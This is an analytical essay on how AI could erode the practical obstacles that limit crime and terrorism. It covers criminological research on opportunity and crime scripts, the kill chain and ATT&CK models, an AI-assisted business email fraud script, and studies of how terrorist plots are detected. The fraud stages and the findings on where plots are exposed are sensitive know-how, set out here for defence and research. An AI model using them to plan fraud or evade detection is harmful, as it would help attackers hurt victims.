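# How AI could remove the practical obstacles that now limit harm from attackers

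## What holds attackers back besides guards, locks and laws?

AI systems can now do a good deal of work that used to need a trained person, including for people who mean harm. How much this increases crime, hacking and terrorism depends partly on what has limited them so far. Societies created some of those limits on purpose, such as guards, locks, passwords and criminal law. Other limits are practical obstacles that nobody created for protection. Even in a town with no police, a burglar needs a free afternoon, a way to carry the goods and someone willing to buy them.

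Natural friction means the effort, skill, time, cost, exposure and need for other people that limit an attack although nobody designed them as a defence. Most people who would like to get past a lock have never learned to pick one. A swindler who writes every letter by hand can send only so many in a day and must buy a stamp for each. Burglars have to find suitable targets, and the criminologists Felson and Clarke (1998) note in *Opportunity Makes the Thief* that burglars visit suburbs in the afternoon because residents are at work or school then. A thief with a bag of jewellery needs other people's help to turn it into cash, and a neighbour weeding the front garden can see who comes up the path. Some people also lose their nerve, like a teenager who walks into a shop meaning to steal, circles the shelves twice and goes home.

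Natural friction hinders attackers without anyone having intended it to, whereas a defence is designed for that purpose. A television's weight is natural friction if it makes the set too heavy to carry off, but bolts fixing it to the wall are a defence. Felson and Clarke use the word "guardian" for anyone whose presence discourages a crime, and they have neighbours and co-workers in mind more than police officers. They write that such guardianship is "often inadvertent". Laws can also create friction unintentionally. Motorcycle theft dropped sharply after several countries made motorcyclists wear helmets. Ronald Clarke (2012), in *Opportunity makes the thief. Really? And so what?*, says this happened because many of these thefts were unplanned, and a thief who rode off without a helmet now stood out at once.

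Natural friction also differs from deterrence by punishment, which relies on fear of what a court may do months later. According to Felson and Clarke, the usual offender thinks less about eventual punishment than about the immediate pleasure of the offence or the risk that someone will step in on the spot. Exposure belongs partly to both categories, since offenders fear witnesses partly because an arrest might follow. The distinction is still useful in practice because nobody maintains natural friction, and there may be no one whose job it is to notice when it weakens. A bank that loses its alarm, by contrast, knows it and buys another.

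### How offenders weigh a situation

The research most relevant to friction is on opportunity reduction, which criminologists call situational crime prevention. This approach tries to prevent crime by changing the circumstances in which people commit it rather than the offender's character. Clarke and his colleagues began this work in the early 1970s at the Home Office, the British interior ministry. In one of his early studies, the way a residential training school was run explained running away better than the personalities and backgrounds of the young people who ran.

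Most criminologists of the time looked for the causes of crime in upbringing, poverty or personality, and did not welcome the idea. Clarke recalls a 1976 reviewer who compared it to "playing with one's toes" and predicted that it would not catch on. The serious objection was that opportunity determines only when and where a crime happens. If so, an offender who meets an obstacle goes elsewhere, which criminologists call displacement, and prevention achieves nothing overall.

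Clarke's answer assumes that offenders calculate little, a point the textbook chapter *Situational measures and mechanisms* stresses. They take some account of the effort, the risk and the likely reward, often hastily and with poor information, without working through every option. They go ahead if the reward looks big enough. People differ in how much they want the reward. Some would go ahead despite almost any effort or risk, while others find the crime barely worth the trouble. A small increase in effort or risk deters only the second group. Few situational measures make a crime impossible, but on this account they can still prevent crimes by deterring people in that group. Their effect depends on the size of the group, which will differ greatly between shoplifting and, say, political assassination.

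Offenders' beliefs about the obstacles also matter. In the 1990s Clarke changed his heading "increasing the effort" to "increasing perceived effort", and did the same for risk. An obstacle can turn people away because it looks worse than it is. If an offender doesn't know about an obstacle, it does little to discourage them, though it may still stop the attempt.

His catalogue of practical measures grew over the years from 12 techniques to 16 and then to 25, the version that Cornish and Clarke (2003) proposed in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*. The 25 fall under five headings, and British police guidance still uses them: the College of Policing's *What is situational crime prevention?* gives the same five. A table from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*, supplies everyday examples:

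| Heading | Example |
|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Steering column locks on cars |
| Increase the risks | Going out in a group at night |
| Reduce the rewards | Unmarked bullion trucks |
| Reduce provocations | Efficient queues and polite service |
| Remove excuses | Written rental agreements |

Cornish and Clarke added provocations to their table last, in response to the psychologist Richard Wortley, who had objected that situations can prompt crime as well as permit it. A crowded bar or a humiliating wait, for example, can give someone a wish to hurt others that they did not arrive with. Cornish and Clarke doubted that this applies to most crimes. Effort and risk are the headings that matter most for natural friction, because they cover skill, time, helpers and witnesses.

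### The British gas case

The best-known evidence that a modest obstacle can have a large effect comes from suicide, where motives run deeper than in most crime. The gas piped into British homes in the 1950s was toxic. During the 1960s and 1970s, the industry switched to a less toxic manufactured gas and then to natural gas from the North Sea. Clarke notes that it did so to save money, not to prevent suicide.

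According to the yearly figures for England and Wales in Felson and Clarke, domestic gas was involved in 2,637 of 5,298 suicides in 1958, about half, and in 8 of 3,944 in 1977. The total also fell, from a peak of 5,714 in 1963 to a low of 3,693 in 1975, a drop of 35 per cent, even though other means remained available throughout. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, point out that suicide was still increasing in most other European countries over those years.

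In a 1973 letter headed *Suicide Prevention*, the sociologist Christopher Bagley attributed the decline "largely to factors other than detoxification of gas". One possible factor was the Samaritans, a charity whose volunteers listen to people in despair. Bagley had compared towns with and without a Samaritan branch and found a benefit. Jennings, Barraclough and Moss (1978) repeated the comparison in *Psychological Medicine*, using four better ways of matching the towns, and found no significant difference. *The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) examined the statistics by age and sex for England and Wales and for Scotland. Gas suicides fell in every group, in step with the toxicity of the supply. Kreitman concluded that neither better psychiatric care nor voluntary agencies could have produced that pattern. The evidence against Bagley is strong on the cause of the fall in gas deaths.

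It is harder to tell how many people switched to other means, and the answer depends on the years compared. Between 1963 and 1975, gas deaths fell by 2,345 a year and deaths by all other means rose by 324. But Lester, in *Controlling Crime Facilitators*, a review of this kind of research, compares 1958 with 1977. Over that longer period, deaths by other means rose from 2,661 to 3,936, an increase equal to nearly half of the fall in gas deaths, and the drop in the total shrinks to 26 per cent. This does not show that half of the people concerned switched, because if suicide was increasing across Europe, some of the additional deaths would have happened even if the gas had not changed.

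Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel (2000), in *Method availability and the prevention of suicide*, found that the extent of switching to other methods varied by age and sex. Among women and younger men, a rise in one other method offset part of the fall in gas deaths. Among older men it offset very little, and deaths by the remaining methods also fell. Results from other countries are mixed. The overall suicide rate did not fall in Scotland or the Netherlands when their gas changed. Clarke and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, attributed this to an unrelated rise in suicide that hid the effect, though they could not rule out switching. Lester found signs of switching in the Dutch figures, but none in Scotland or Northern Ireland. The broadest source is *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025), a review of 20 earlier reviews that together cover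 179 studies of gas and other means. It concludes that several kinds of restriction work, but rates the quality of 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low.

The switch to less toxic household gas very probably saved a great many lives in England and Wales, though fewer than the raw fall in gas deaths suggests. Clarke and Mayhew argued that if removing an opportunity can prevent an act as deeply motivated as suicide, it should also prevent crimes, most of which are less strongly motivated. But the gas figures are mainly evidence about strength of motive, not persistence. The inference is therefore reasonable for a joyrider, but weaker for a professional fraudster, who can try again every working day and earns a living by finding ways round obstacles, and weaker still for an organised group that can share out the work.

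### When friction wears away

The gas case involved adding an obstacle, whereas the worry about AI is that it will remove them, and the two effects need not be the same size. Felson and Clarke think that if taking opportunities away reduces crime, supplying more of them must increase it. Their evidence is burglary, which grew more common on both sides of the Atlantic in the 1960s and 1970s. Transistors and plastics had made household goods lighter, and they report that the best predictor of a year's burglary rate was the weight of the smallest television set on sale. More homes also stood empty in the daytime as women took paid jobs, so it is hard to tell how much lighter televisions contributed, and two trends over the same twenty years can match by chance. The case is still a very good illustration of natural friction disappearing while nobody was watching for it, because manufacturers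 had never thought of a television's weight as protection against theft.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, applies the same thought to the technology in *Levels of Friction* (2025). The essay places every activity on a scale from 0 to 6, based on how easy it is to do and what happens to someone who tries. At level 0 an activity is automatic or the default. At 1 it is legal, advertised and nearly effortless, and at 2 it is available with some annoyance. Level 3 covers things that are illegal or tricky enough to risk real trouble. At 4 the authorities try hard to stop people, as they do with murder, and at 5 they will "move the world" to do so; his examples are terrorism and nuclear weapons. Level 6 is for things that are physically impossible. The scale is broader than natural friction because it counts laws, social disapproval and inconvenience together.

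Mowshowitz argues that paperwork and phone calls waste people's lives, and he would gladly hand them to a machine. But he worries about friction that is "load bearing", meaning that some arrangement people value would fail without it. A shop can offer generous refunds because returning things is a nuisance and few people abuse the offer. An employer could read every application because applying took an evening. Defence against crime often relies on friction too. Full protection against a determined thief or fraudster is far too expensive, so people settle for enough friction to deter most of those who might try.

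He thinks current AI mostly moves activities from level 2 to level 1, whether they are good or bad, so it helps people contest unfair bills but also helps them file thousands of bogus claims. He thinks job advertisements in the software industry have already stopped working for this reason, and he expects courts to come under strain if filing a lawsuit becomes cheap. Defendants will have AI too, but he considers that a partial remedy at best. More capable systems might then make activities at levels 3, 4 and 5 easy.

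The essay makes this argument without data on crime, and its main example of friction removed, the spread of sports betting apps in America, concerns a legal product that companies advertised heavily. Mowshowitz's claim that people adjust to lower friction slowly and then quickly would also be difficult to test, because a few quiet years would prove little either way. The essay adds to the criminologists' work by observing that one general-purpose technology can lower many kinds of friction in the same few years, whereas lighter televisions made burglary easier but not forgery.

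### Terms for the AI side

How far AI lowers friction for an attacker depends on what the system can do without help. A chatbot can explain how to fill in a form, but the user still has to fill it in. An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction. If asked to arrange a trip, it searches, compares prices, books and pays. Advice mostly reduces the skill an attacker needs, while an agent can also save time and perhaps remove the need for a helper.

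Uplift is how much better, faster or more cheaply a person can do a harmful task with AI than with the other means available. If a library book or a search engine would have worked just as well, the AI provides no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming.

A misuse safeguard is a measure meant to stop people from using an AI system to do harm. For example, the developer may train the system to refuse certain requests, or may close the accounts of customers who keep making them. These safeguards are designed defences, and they fit Mowshowitz's recommendation to add other friction on purpose where useful friction has gone.

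The best place for an added obstacle is a chokepoint, a step that most attackers must pass, that is hard to replace, and at which someone can intervene. A burglar's need for transport is not a chokepoint, since almost any car will do. The need for a buyer is closer to being one when the loot is so rare that only a handful of dealers could sell it and the police know who they are. Identifying chokepoints requires a description of the whole crime from preparation to aftermath, which criminologists call a crime script.

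## How is an attack broken down into steps?

The criminologist Derek Cornish introduced the crime script in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994). He wrote that people who designed preventive measures at the time had only fragments of information about how crimes unfold, so they concentrated on a few moments such as the choice of target. Professional habits could also limit the information people collected. Police officers who want to identify stolen cars, for instance, may learn a lot about how thieves disguise them but collect less information that would help prevent the thefts.

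### Scenes, cast and props

Cornish took the idea of a script from cognitive science. In 1977 Roger Schank and Robert Abelson suggested that people know what to do in a restaurant because they have a mental script for it: enter, wait for a table, get the menu, order, eat, get the bill, pay and leave. Earlier events make later ones possible. The script has variants, which Cornish calls tracks, so someone who knows restaurants in general can manage in a cafeteria.

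A crime script divides an offence into scenes in the same way. Each scene has actions, a location, props (such as a van) and a cast, which includes victims and bystanders as well as offenders. It may also need certain conditions, such as an empty street, and if one is missing the offender has to wait, improvise or give up. Unlike diners and waiters, who want the same thing, many of the people in a crime don't want to take part or don't know that they are. Cornish therefore thought that the main task of a crime script is to deal with obstacles.

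To help analysts find gaps in their knowledge, he offered a "universal script" of nine stages meant to fit any crime. It runs from preparation and entry to the setting, through the conditions and smaller actions that make the main act possible, to the act itself, its aftermath and the exit. An analyst who works through the list will notice if, say, nobody has recorded how the offenders prepared. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 35* gives a simplified version of Cornish's script for joyriding, with possible responses at every stage:

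| Stage | Possible responses |
|---|---|
| Preparing | Controls on the sale of certain equipment |
| Entering the car park | Barriers, attendants, few entrances |
| Waiting without attracting notice | Cameras or regular patrols |
| Choosing a car | Visible protection on tempting vehicles |
| Taking the car | Alarms, immobilisers, a clear view of the car park |
| Leaving the car park | Attendants or exit barriers |
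| Driving and abandoning the car | Vehicle tracking, a watch on dumping sites |

Only one of these rows describes what most people would call the theft. The others show further chances to intervene, which is the main practical reason for writing a script. Cornish pointed out that the criminal law already covers some of the early stages, through offences such as conspiracy and going equipped to steal. But an intervention has to match the script the thief is following. Watching the waste ground where joyriders abandon cars won't stop a thief who ships cars abroad.

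Cornish also used the stages to list ways an attempt to steal a fast car can fail, including through the thieves' own poor planning. This use of scripts is the most relevant to natural friction, because an attempt can fail at a scene that calls for skill, patience or a reliable partner even if nobody is defending the car. He advised researchers to ask offenders about crimes they had bungled or abandoned, as well as those they had completed, because such accounts help show where the difficulties are.

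The same analysis covers the need for helpers. In complex crimes, different people often perform different scenes, and someone has to find them. If few suitable people are available, the organisers must keep using the same ones or accept less suitable stand-ins. Many kinds of crime also depend on the same services, such as buying stolen goods or laundering money, so one service can be a chokepoint for several crimes.

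### Alternative routes

Cornish thought of a crime script as a set of possible routes rather than a fixed sequence. His example was "ringing", the theft and disguise of cars for resale, which has at least five scenes: theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal. If each scene can be carried out in two ways, there are 32 possible routes to the same result. Ten scenes with three options each would give 59,049. Many of these routes would fail in practice. Cornish drew the scenes as a row of cubes that turn independently, which he called a script permutator, and compared it to a slot machine, on which not every combination wins. Offenders settle on a few combinations that have worked, and others may emerge when circumstances change.

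Blocking one way of carrying out a scene stops the crime only if no other way will work. Cornish suggested using the permutator to anticipate displacement when planning a measure. The best candidate for a chokepoint is a scene with only one workable version, and a scene that can be carried out a dozen ways is a poor candidate even if it appears in every case file.

### How analysts build a script

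Researchers have since scripted crimes ranging from illegal waste dumping and wildlife poaching to attacks by lone terrorists, but few have explained how they wrote the scripts. *Toward a More Structured Crime Modelling Method* (Dehghanniri and Borrion, 2016) found 473 studies that mentioned crime scripts or cited Cornish, of which only 83 gave any details of how the scripts were made. The paper pieced together eight stages from those 83 studies. The analyst defines the crime and the purpose of the script, decides what information it needs, selects sources, checks and supplements them, extracts the relevant facts, chooses a form of presentation, arranges the material and evaluates the result.

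Most of the studies relied on records made for other purposes, such as court files and offenders' statements in police reports. Analysts can cross-check these against one another. Basamanowicz and Bouchard, who studied online piracy groups, started from court proceedings and then used other sources to verify and supplement them. Interviews can supply details missing from the files. But practised offenders may carry out a step so quickly and automatically that they have trouble describing it, and Cornish warned that an interviewer needs to know the crime well to prompt them. Investigators and other experts can fill some of the remaining gaps. Where evidence is still missing, the analyst must either leave a blank or imagine what an offender would do, and a reader of the finished script may be unable to tell which parts were imagined.

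Researchers neglect evaluation, the stage that should catch such problems. Several of the studies mentioned the need to assess scripts, but Dehghanniri and Borrion found none that explicitly did so.

### The kill chain and ATT&CK

Computer security has its own step-by-step models of attacks. One of the earliest is the kill chain, which *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) adapted from American military doctrine for the defence company Lockheed Martin. The paper mentions situational crime prevention, an approach from criminology, as related work.

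Hutchins and colleagues divide an intrusion into seven stages that happen in a fixed order. In reconnaissance, the intruder chooses and researches a target, and in weaponization, they prepare a malicious file. Delivery gets the file to the target, exploitation sets its code running, and installation gives the intruder lasting access. Command and control opens a channel that lets the intruder direct the attack from outside. The last stage is "actions on objectives", most often copying data. The intruder has to complete every stage, so blocking any one of them defeats the attempt. Hutchins and colleagues therefore matched defences to the stages. For example, an alert employee may notice a suspicious delivery, and an up-to-date program may be immune to the exploitation.

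The paper's argument concerns patient, well-funded intruders who keep coming back. They reuse tools because making new ones each time would be uneconomical, so defenders who have reconstructed one attempt can recognise parts of the next. One example in the paper covers three attempts over seven months. In December the defenders blocked the delivery, then examined the attempt and found that it exploited a software flaw they had no defence against. In March the intruders got past the earlier detections by using the same exploit with a different file and means of delivery, but a defence at another stage stopped them. By June the defenders had protection at several successive stages.

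Hutchins and colleagues conclude that these intruders have no inherent advantage over defenders. But that holds only while defenders learn faster than intruders change. It also depends on a practical obstacle, the cost of new tools, which makes intruders repeat themselves.

The kill chain is a useful reminder for an organisation to defend several stages and to study failed attempts as carefully as successful ones. But Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, considers the chain's linear sequence of seven steps too rigid for many attacks.

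ATT&CK is a catalogue of intruders' behaviour that MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, began in 2013. Its "tactics" are an intruder's immediate aims, such as obtaining passwords, and its "techniques" are ways of achieving them. The tactics have no fixed order. As MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains, an intrusion need not include every tactic, because an intruder's aims change along the way. MITRE draws mainly on public reports of incidents and revises the catalogue twice a year. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 edition has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company and cloud systems, including new techniques that involve AI. Security teams can use the catalogue to agree on names and check which techniques their defences would detect.

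MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense maintains Attack Flow, a companion to ATT&CK that links the catalogue's techniques into diagrams that can branch and loop. Unlike the catalogue, the diagrams show how an attack unfolds, including how one technique sets up another and how intruders recover from failure. Cornish's permutator similarly shows alternative routes. Talos compares ATT&CK's techniques to building blocks, Attack Flow diagrams to engineering blueprints, and a crime script to an artist's impression of the finished building. A crime script leaves out technical detail, but people without technical training can discuss it.

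A script also covers the aftermath, which matters a great deal when the motive is money. The kill chain ends once the intruder has achieved the objective inside the network, but a thief with stolen data still has to cash out, or turn the data into money they can keep. ATT&CK has a similar gap. MITRE's separate catalogue for fraud (2026) adds two tactics that ATT&CK lacks: "positioning", which means preparing accounts or data after gaining access, and "monetization". *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework* (Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) explains that fraud analysts built the catalogue from real incidents, starting with fraud against banks. The catalogue includes only behaviour whose effects the bank can see, which keeps it practical for bank staff but makes it a poor guide to anything fraudsters do out of the bank's sight, such as finding helpers.

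### A worked example: the fake request for payment

In business email compromise, someone who can authorise payments receives a message that seems to come from a superior and asks for an urgent transfer. Talos published a crime script for this fraud in 2026, after an attempt on a small community sports club. The message asked for a modest sum and gave a plausible reason, but its tone was not quite right, which made the treasurer suspicious.

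The first four steps of the script are research, in which the attacker finds a victim, chooses whom to impersonate and works out a pretext. The attacker then tailors a message (step 5) and delivers it (step 6), and the victim responds (step 7). Talos thinks that AI can automate steps 1 to 4 and the tailoring in step 5. The research used to take so much time that attackers mostly pursued larger businesses, and on this account that was the best protection a small club had. Once the research takes little time, it becomes worthwhile to take small sums from many victims.

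Talos proposes defences against every step of the script. For steps 1 to 4, defenders could create fictitious organisations for attackers' AI agents to find, then block anyone who sends them a message. At step 5, AI companies could look for repeated patterns of this kind of research and writing, although Talos concedes that malicious requests are hard to distinguish from ordinary business. It considers step 6, delivery, the most effective place to intervene, because email services can limit or block accounts that behave oddly or send unusually large numbers of messages. For step 7, it recommends teaching people about the fraud, requiring verified purchase orders, and delaying payments.

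Delivery is close to a chokepoint, because the fraud fails if the message never arrives, and the email service can block it. But Talos gives no figures for how well this blocking works. The delay before payment may deserve as much attention. A scammer has to launder the money before anyone discovers the fraud, so a delay gives the organisation time to check, even if the message was convincing.

The script is an illustration, which Talos introduces as one "we can imagine", and we can't tell from one attempt on one club how much more often small organisations now face this fraud. Going through the steps one at a time is more useful, because it separates those that used to take the attacker many hours from those that depend on someone else's response. Researchers at Google DeepMind have done something similar for hacking, more systematically.

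### How reliable are scripts?

Researchers can test the method by having several people script the same crime. In *Goal-driven Elaboration of Crime Scripts*, Dehghanniri compared 21 scripts of one filmed shop robbery. The scripts tended to cover the same key stages but differed greatly in completeness. In another experiment, participants watched a film of a bank card theft, and some were told beforehand what their script was for. Those participants tended to include details that suited the purpose and leave out others. For example, someone writing for security camera operators might omit a detail that the bank would need. So if a script lacks a step, the offender may not have needed it or the analyst may have missed it.

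Published scripts also vary. Madarie, Weulen Kranenbarg and de Poot (2024), in *Introducing object-oriented modelling to cybercrime scripting*, found that some cybercrime scripts had as few as three stages and that researchers called the same unit a phase, stage, scene or step. Cornish's categories also fit the online world awkwardly. A messaging app can be both a prop and a location, and "tool" may refer to a web browser in one script and a stolen password in another. Since few analysts describe their procedure, Madarie and colleagues repeat Borrion's 2013 complaint that confidence in a script rests "almost entirely" on the credibility of its author.

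The universal stages were supposed to provide some uniformity, but they are hard to apply. Deciding whether an action is a "precondition" or an "instrumental initiation" can take more work than finding out what the offender did. Many analysts therefore merge stages, but a merged stage may hide a point where someone could have intervened.

Two replies try to make scripting more disciplined. In one, Dehghanniri accepts that purpose affects what people notice, and recommends stating the purpose at the start and choosing information to suit it. This makes a script more useful to the people who commissioned it, but riskier for anyone who uses it for another purpose.

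Madarie and colleagues propose adding two standard software engineering diagrams to the written narrative. One shows the people and things involved, with their properties and relationships. The other shows the order of the actions, including simultaneous ones, which a simple list cannot represent. A common format should make omissions and disagreements easier to spot, and analysts could eventually turn the diagrams into computer models. But the paper only illustrates the method with a phishing script, so it is still unclear whether different analysts would draw matching diagrams of the same crime.

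Better diagrams of an attack cannot make up for cases missing from the sources. Court files describe people the police caught, and public incident reports describe intrusions that someone noticed and chose to publish. People who gave up while preparing, or whose crimes were never discovered, mostly leave no record. A script based on these sources can therefore be accurate about its cases and still be misleading about attackers in general.

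Scripts also go out of date. Cornish expected offenders to practise, compare notes and borrow from one another. He thought joyriders might have copied the burning of stolen cars from armed robbers or terrorists, who did it to destroy evidence, and that the joyriders may have done it for excitement. He offered scripts "as a metaphor rather than a mechanism" and wanted people to judge such tools by their usefulness. By that standard, an old script still has some value because it can show which steps once took skill, time or a partner, even if AI has since made some of them easier.

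A list of the steps in an attack cannot show how much each one holds attackers back. A step that stops one attempt in a hundred and a step that stops ninety each take up one line. Telling them apart requires records of many attempts, including failed ones.

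## Where do terrorist plots fail or get stopped?

Terrorism is one of the few crimes whose unsuccessful attempts are well documented, because governments prosecute people for planning attacks as well as for carrying them out. Court papers and news reports describe how far the planners got, and several research teams have collected these accounts. A plot fails when the plotters make a mistake or change their minds, and it is foiled when someone else stops it. Failure mostly reflects natural friction, such as a lack of skill or nerve. Foiling depends on friction as well as defence, because the police can act only once plotters have exposed themselves to somebody.

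### Jihadist plots against the United States

START, a terrorism research consortium based at the University of Maryland, used news reports and government documents to study 121 jihadist plots from 1993 to 2017. Its report, *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), gives each plot one or more of four labels, since one part of a plot may work while another goes wrong. A plot is "completed" if the plotters carried out their intended actions to the final stage, whatever the effect, and "successful" if they achieved the violent act they had planned, however many people died. "Failed" and "foiled" have the meanings given above, and foiling includes intervention by friends, relatives and passers-by as well as the authorities.

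Of the 121 plots, 15 succeeded completely and ten succeeded in part. Outsiders wholly or partly foiled about 99 (82 per cent). The plotters' own failures played a part in only 16. Of those 16 plots, six failed completely, three had some success, and someone also intervened in the other seven.

Surveillance was the main means of foiling the plot in 36.2 per cent of cases and informants in 28.7 per cent. Tips from the community accounted for 13.8 per cent, intervention in the field for 12.8 per cent, separate investigations for 4.2 per cent and tips from relatives for 3.2 per cent. Government surveillance and informants therefore mattered much more than tips from the public, although a tip can also prompt surveillance.

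For the 114 plots with enough information, START also recorded how far each plot had got when someone discovered it and how far it went in the end. The stages don't always come in the same order, because some people choose a target before they look for the means.

| Stage | Plots first discovered here | Plots that ended here |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating intent | 61 | 14 |
| Acquiring capability | 13 | 30 |
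| Practice and training | 1 | 2 |
| Laying out a plan | 6 | 26 |
| Implementation | 30 | 42 |
| After the fact | 3 | – |

The authorities discovered 61 of the plots, more than half, while the plotters were still telling someone what they wanted to do. They stopped 13 of these immediately and another 21 while the plotters were looking for the means to attack. They let 14 continue until there was a plan, probably to collect enough evidence for a prosecution, and 12 until the moment of attack. In most of those 12, undercover officers had supplied weapons that did not work.

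Investigators who missed the early talk usually missed the preparations too. Of the other 53 plots, they discovered 20 in the three middle stages and 30 only during implementation. In these cases, acquiring the means exposed far fewer plots than conversation did, even though it looks like a promising place to intervene when a plot is laid out as a crime script.

*The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011), an earlier study of 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets over 25 years, similarly found that conventional law enforcement had stopped most of them. The two studies are not fully independent, because Dahl was also on the START team and the periods they cover overlap.

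### Attackers who work alone

If talking to others exposes plots, people who work alone should get further. Two-thirds of START's plots involved one person, but only 14 per cent involved true lone actors, who had no outside guidance and no face-to-face contact with anyone they thought shared their beliefs. Among the confirmed and possible lone actors, 63.2 per cent had some success, compared with 21 per cent of all plots. *Who Commits Terrorism Alone?* (Schuurman and Carthy, 2023) reviews other research with similar results. Lone actors tend to prepare less and use simpler methods, and their plots more often reach the attack stage. Group plots are more complex and potentially deadlier, but easier to detect.

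However, START's definition exaggerates the difference. A solitary plotter who confides in an undercover officer no longer counts as a true lone actor, because he has met someone he takes for a fellow believer. The lone group therefore excludes many of the plotters whom informants and undercover officers caught. The group is also small, with 19 cases, of which 12 make up the 63.2 per cent.

Lone actors are not especially secretive either. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) coded 198 variables for 55 lone actors in Europe and North America, most of them active before 2011. One of its main subjects was leakage, which means revealing intent or preparation to others before an attack, deliberately or not.

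| Behaviour before the attack or arrest | Share of the 55 | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Told others about their extremist convictions | 86% | 7% |
| Gave others the idea that they were up to something suspicious and perhaps violent | 58% | 7% |
| Said they wanted to commit some kind of attack | About a third | 11% |
| Revealed a specific intention | 26% | 7% |
| Took measures to keep the plot secret | 26% | 18% |
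| Came into contact with the authorities while planning | 49% | 7% |
| Were under suspicion of terrorism while planning | 27% | 11% |

On average, leakage began years before the attack or arrest. Direct threats to the intended target came later, about five months before. Dates were often missing or approximate, so Schuurman and colleagues call the timing suggestive.

These lone actors also depended on other people more than the name implies. Some 62 per cent had contact with radicals, extremists or terrorists, and 31 per cent had at some point belonged to or taken part in such a group. Other people helped 16 per cent with planning and 29 per cent with preparation. Contacts also supplied approval, and people find it easier to overcome their own reluctance when others they respect call violence effective and acceptable.

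Despite this talk, 74 per cent of the 55 went on to carry out an attack, though some of the attacks failed. That share is a poor guide to lone actors in general, because the researchers chose cases with plenty of published information about the preparation, and journalists write more about attacks than about arrests. Choosing cases this way may also inflate the leakage figures, since a case is easier to document when many people knew something beforehand.

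The rate was lower in a broader European sample. *Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Ellis and Pantucci, 2016), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, used a database of 120 perpetrators and found that 46 per cent had leaked their extreme views or intent. Journalists had covered many of these cases thinly, so some leakage probably went unrecorded. The true rate may lie between the two figures, but even at the lower figure, almost half of the perpetrators gave some warning.

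Religiously inspired and right-wing perpetrators tended to leak their plans to different audiences. Friends or family received 45 per cent of the leakage by religiously inspired perpetrators but only 18 per cent of the leakage by right-wing perpetrators, who leaked more online. The police also found the two groups differently. Excluding people identified during or just after an attack, 88 per cent of interventions in religiously inspired cases came from intelligence work. Among right-wing extremists, 40 per cent came to light partly by chance. Police arrested one man for urinating on a railway platform and only then uncovered his plans. Ellis and Pantucci infer that security services were watching religious extremists much more closely. Whether carelessness exposes a plot can therefore depend on whether anyone is watching the plotter.

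### Where others could step in

PRIME, a European Union project that ran from 2014 to 2017, tried to turn such findings into a crime script that marked points for intervention. PRIME's *Final Publishable Summary Report* describes a dataset of 125 lone-actor cases and a script with three phases: radicalisation, attack preparation and attack. Most crime scripts list only physical actions. PRIME added psychological changes, reasoning that a measure might also work by altering what a person believes or feels able to do.

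The researchers linked the events in a Bayesian network, a model that gives the probability of each event depending on which others have occurred. When a user enters a known fact about a case, the model recalculates the probabilities of the other events. The method worked in a trial on a small set of detailed cases, but those cases held too little information for usable results, so the final version relied on the large dataset. The team derived its "pinch points", or opportunities for intervention, from this network and from separate scripts for each phase.

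*Countering Lone-Actor Terrorism*, by Gradoń, presents the non-sensitive parts of PRIME's confidential report on countermeasures. His team interviewed 132 officers from police forces and other security services in 15 countries. The counterterrorism specialists among them called leakage one of their main tools, provided someone reports it and the authorities take it seriously. A Toronto investigator said many people who hear such talk think the speaker is just letting off steam. The interviews show how officers think about leakage, but they can't be used to estimate how often it stops an attack, because Gradoń chose countries where he could get access and the interviews varied too much for statistics.

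American school shootings show that many warnings of an attack can go unreported. Gradoń cites a 2004 study by the US Secret Service and the Department of Education, which found that in more than three-quarters of the school attacks it examined, at least one other person had known that the attacker was considering or planning an attack. Most of those who knew were friends, schoolmates or siblings. Ellis and Pantucci cite research suggesting that people close to a possible terrorist may also hesitate to report their concerns, because they are unwilling to see a friend as an extremist or afraid of damaging the friendship. PRIME's review found very little guidance on how to persuade people to report.

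Leakage is therefore a good opportunity to stop a plot, but it is not a true chokepoint because no attack requires it. The need for other people is a better candidate, at least for attackers who cannot manage without help or approval. Bouhana, who led PRIME, argues in *Analysing lone actor terrorism* that motivation lasts only while a person keeps seeing the provocation, the likely reward and their own ability in the same way. Companions who share that view help to keep it steady, which she thinks may explain why lone plots are rare. On her account, solitude makes a plot harder to detect but also harder to sustain. An AI system that replaced helpers could therefore affect both.

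### What stings do to the figures

In START's data, exposure stopped far more plots than incompetence did. Police stings complicate that comparison. In a typical sting, the FBI introduces an informant or undercover agent to a suspect and offers help planning and preparing an attack. *American jihadi terrorism* (Gruenewald, Klein and colleagues, 2016) compared jihadist killings in the United States with unsuccessful plots between 1990 and 2014. Undercover agents took part in 42 per cent of the unsuccessful plots and informants in more than 64 per cent.

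The comparison gives some reason to doubt that the people in those plots were as capable as the killers, and therefore that each arrest prevented a likely attack. Explosives, which demand technical skill, featured in 67 per cent of the unsuccessful plots but in only 8 per cent of the killings, excluding the 2002 Beltway sniper attacks, which would have dominated the figures. In 23 per cent of the unsuccessful plots, at least one person had travelled abroad to fight or train, compared with 38 per cent of the killings, though that difference was not statistically significant. Plotters also had more previous arrests than the killers. Gruenewald and colleagues suggest that many plotters were enthusiasts without the knowledge, skill or resources for what they planned. They add that the FBI's wider powers after 2001 led it to pursue people whom earlier investigators would have left alone, so part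 of the difference may reflect a change in policing.

Stings have little effect on the share of plots that were foiled. START's percentages imply that informants were the main means of foiling 27 plots, and that outsiders foiled about 77 per cent of the rest. Stings matter more to how the figure is interpreted, because some of the foiled plotters would probably have failed or given up if the police had left them alone. The police get credit for stopping those plots, although practical obstacles would have stopped them anyway.

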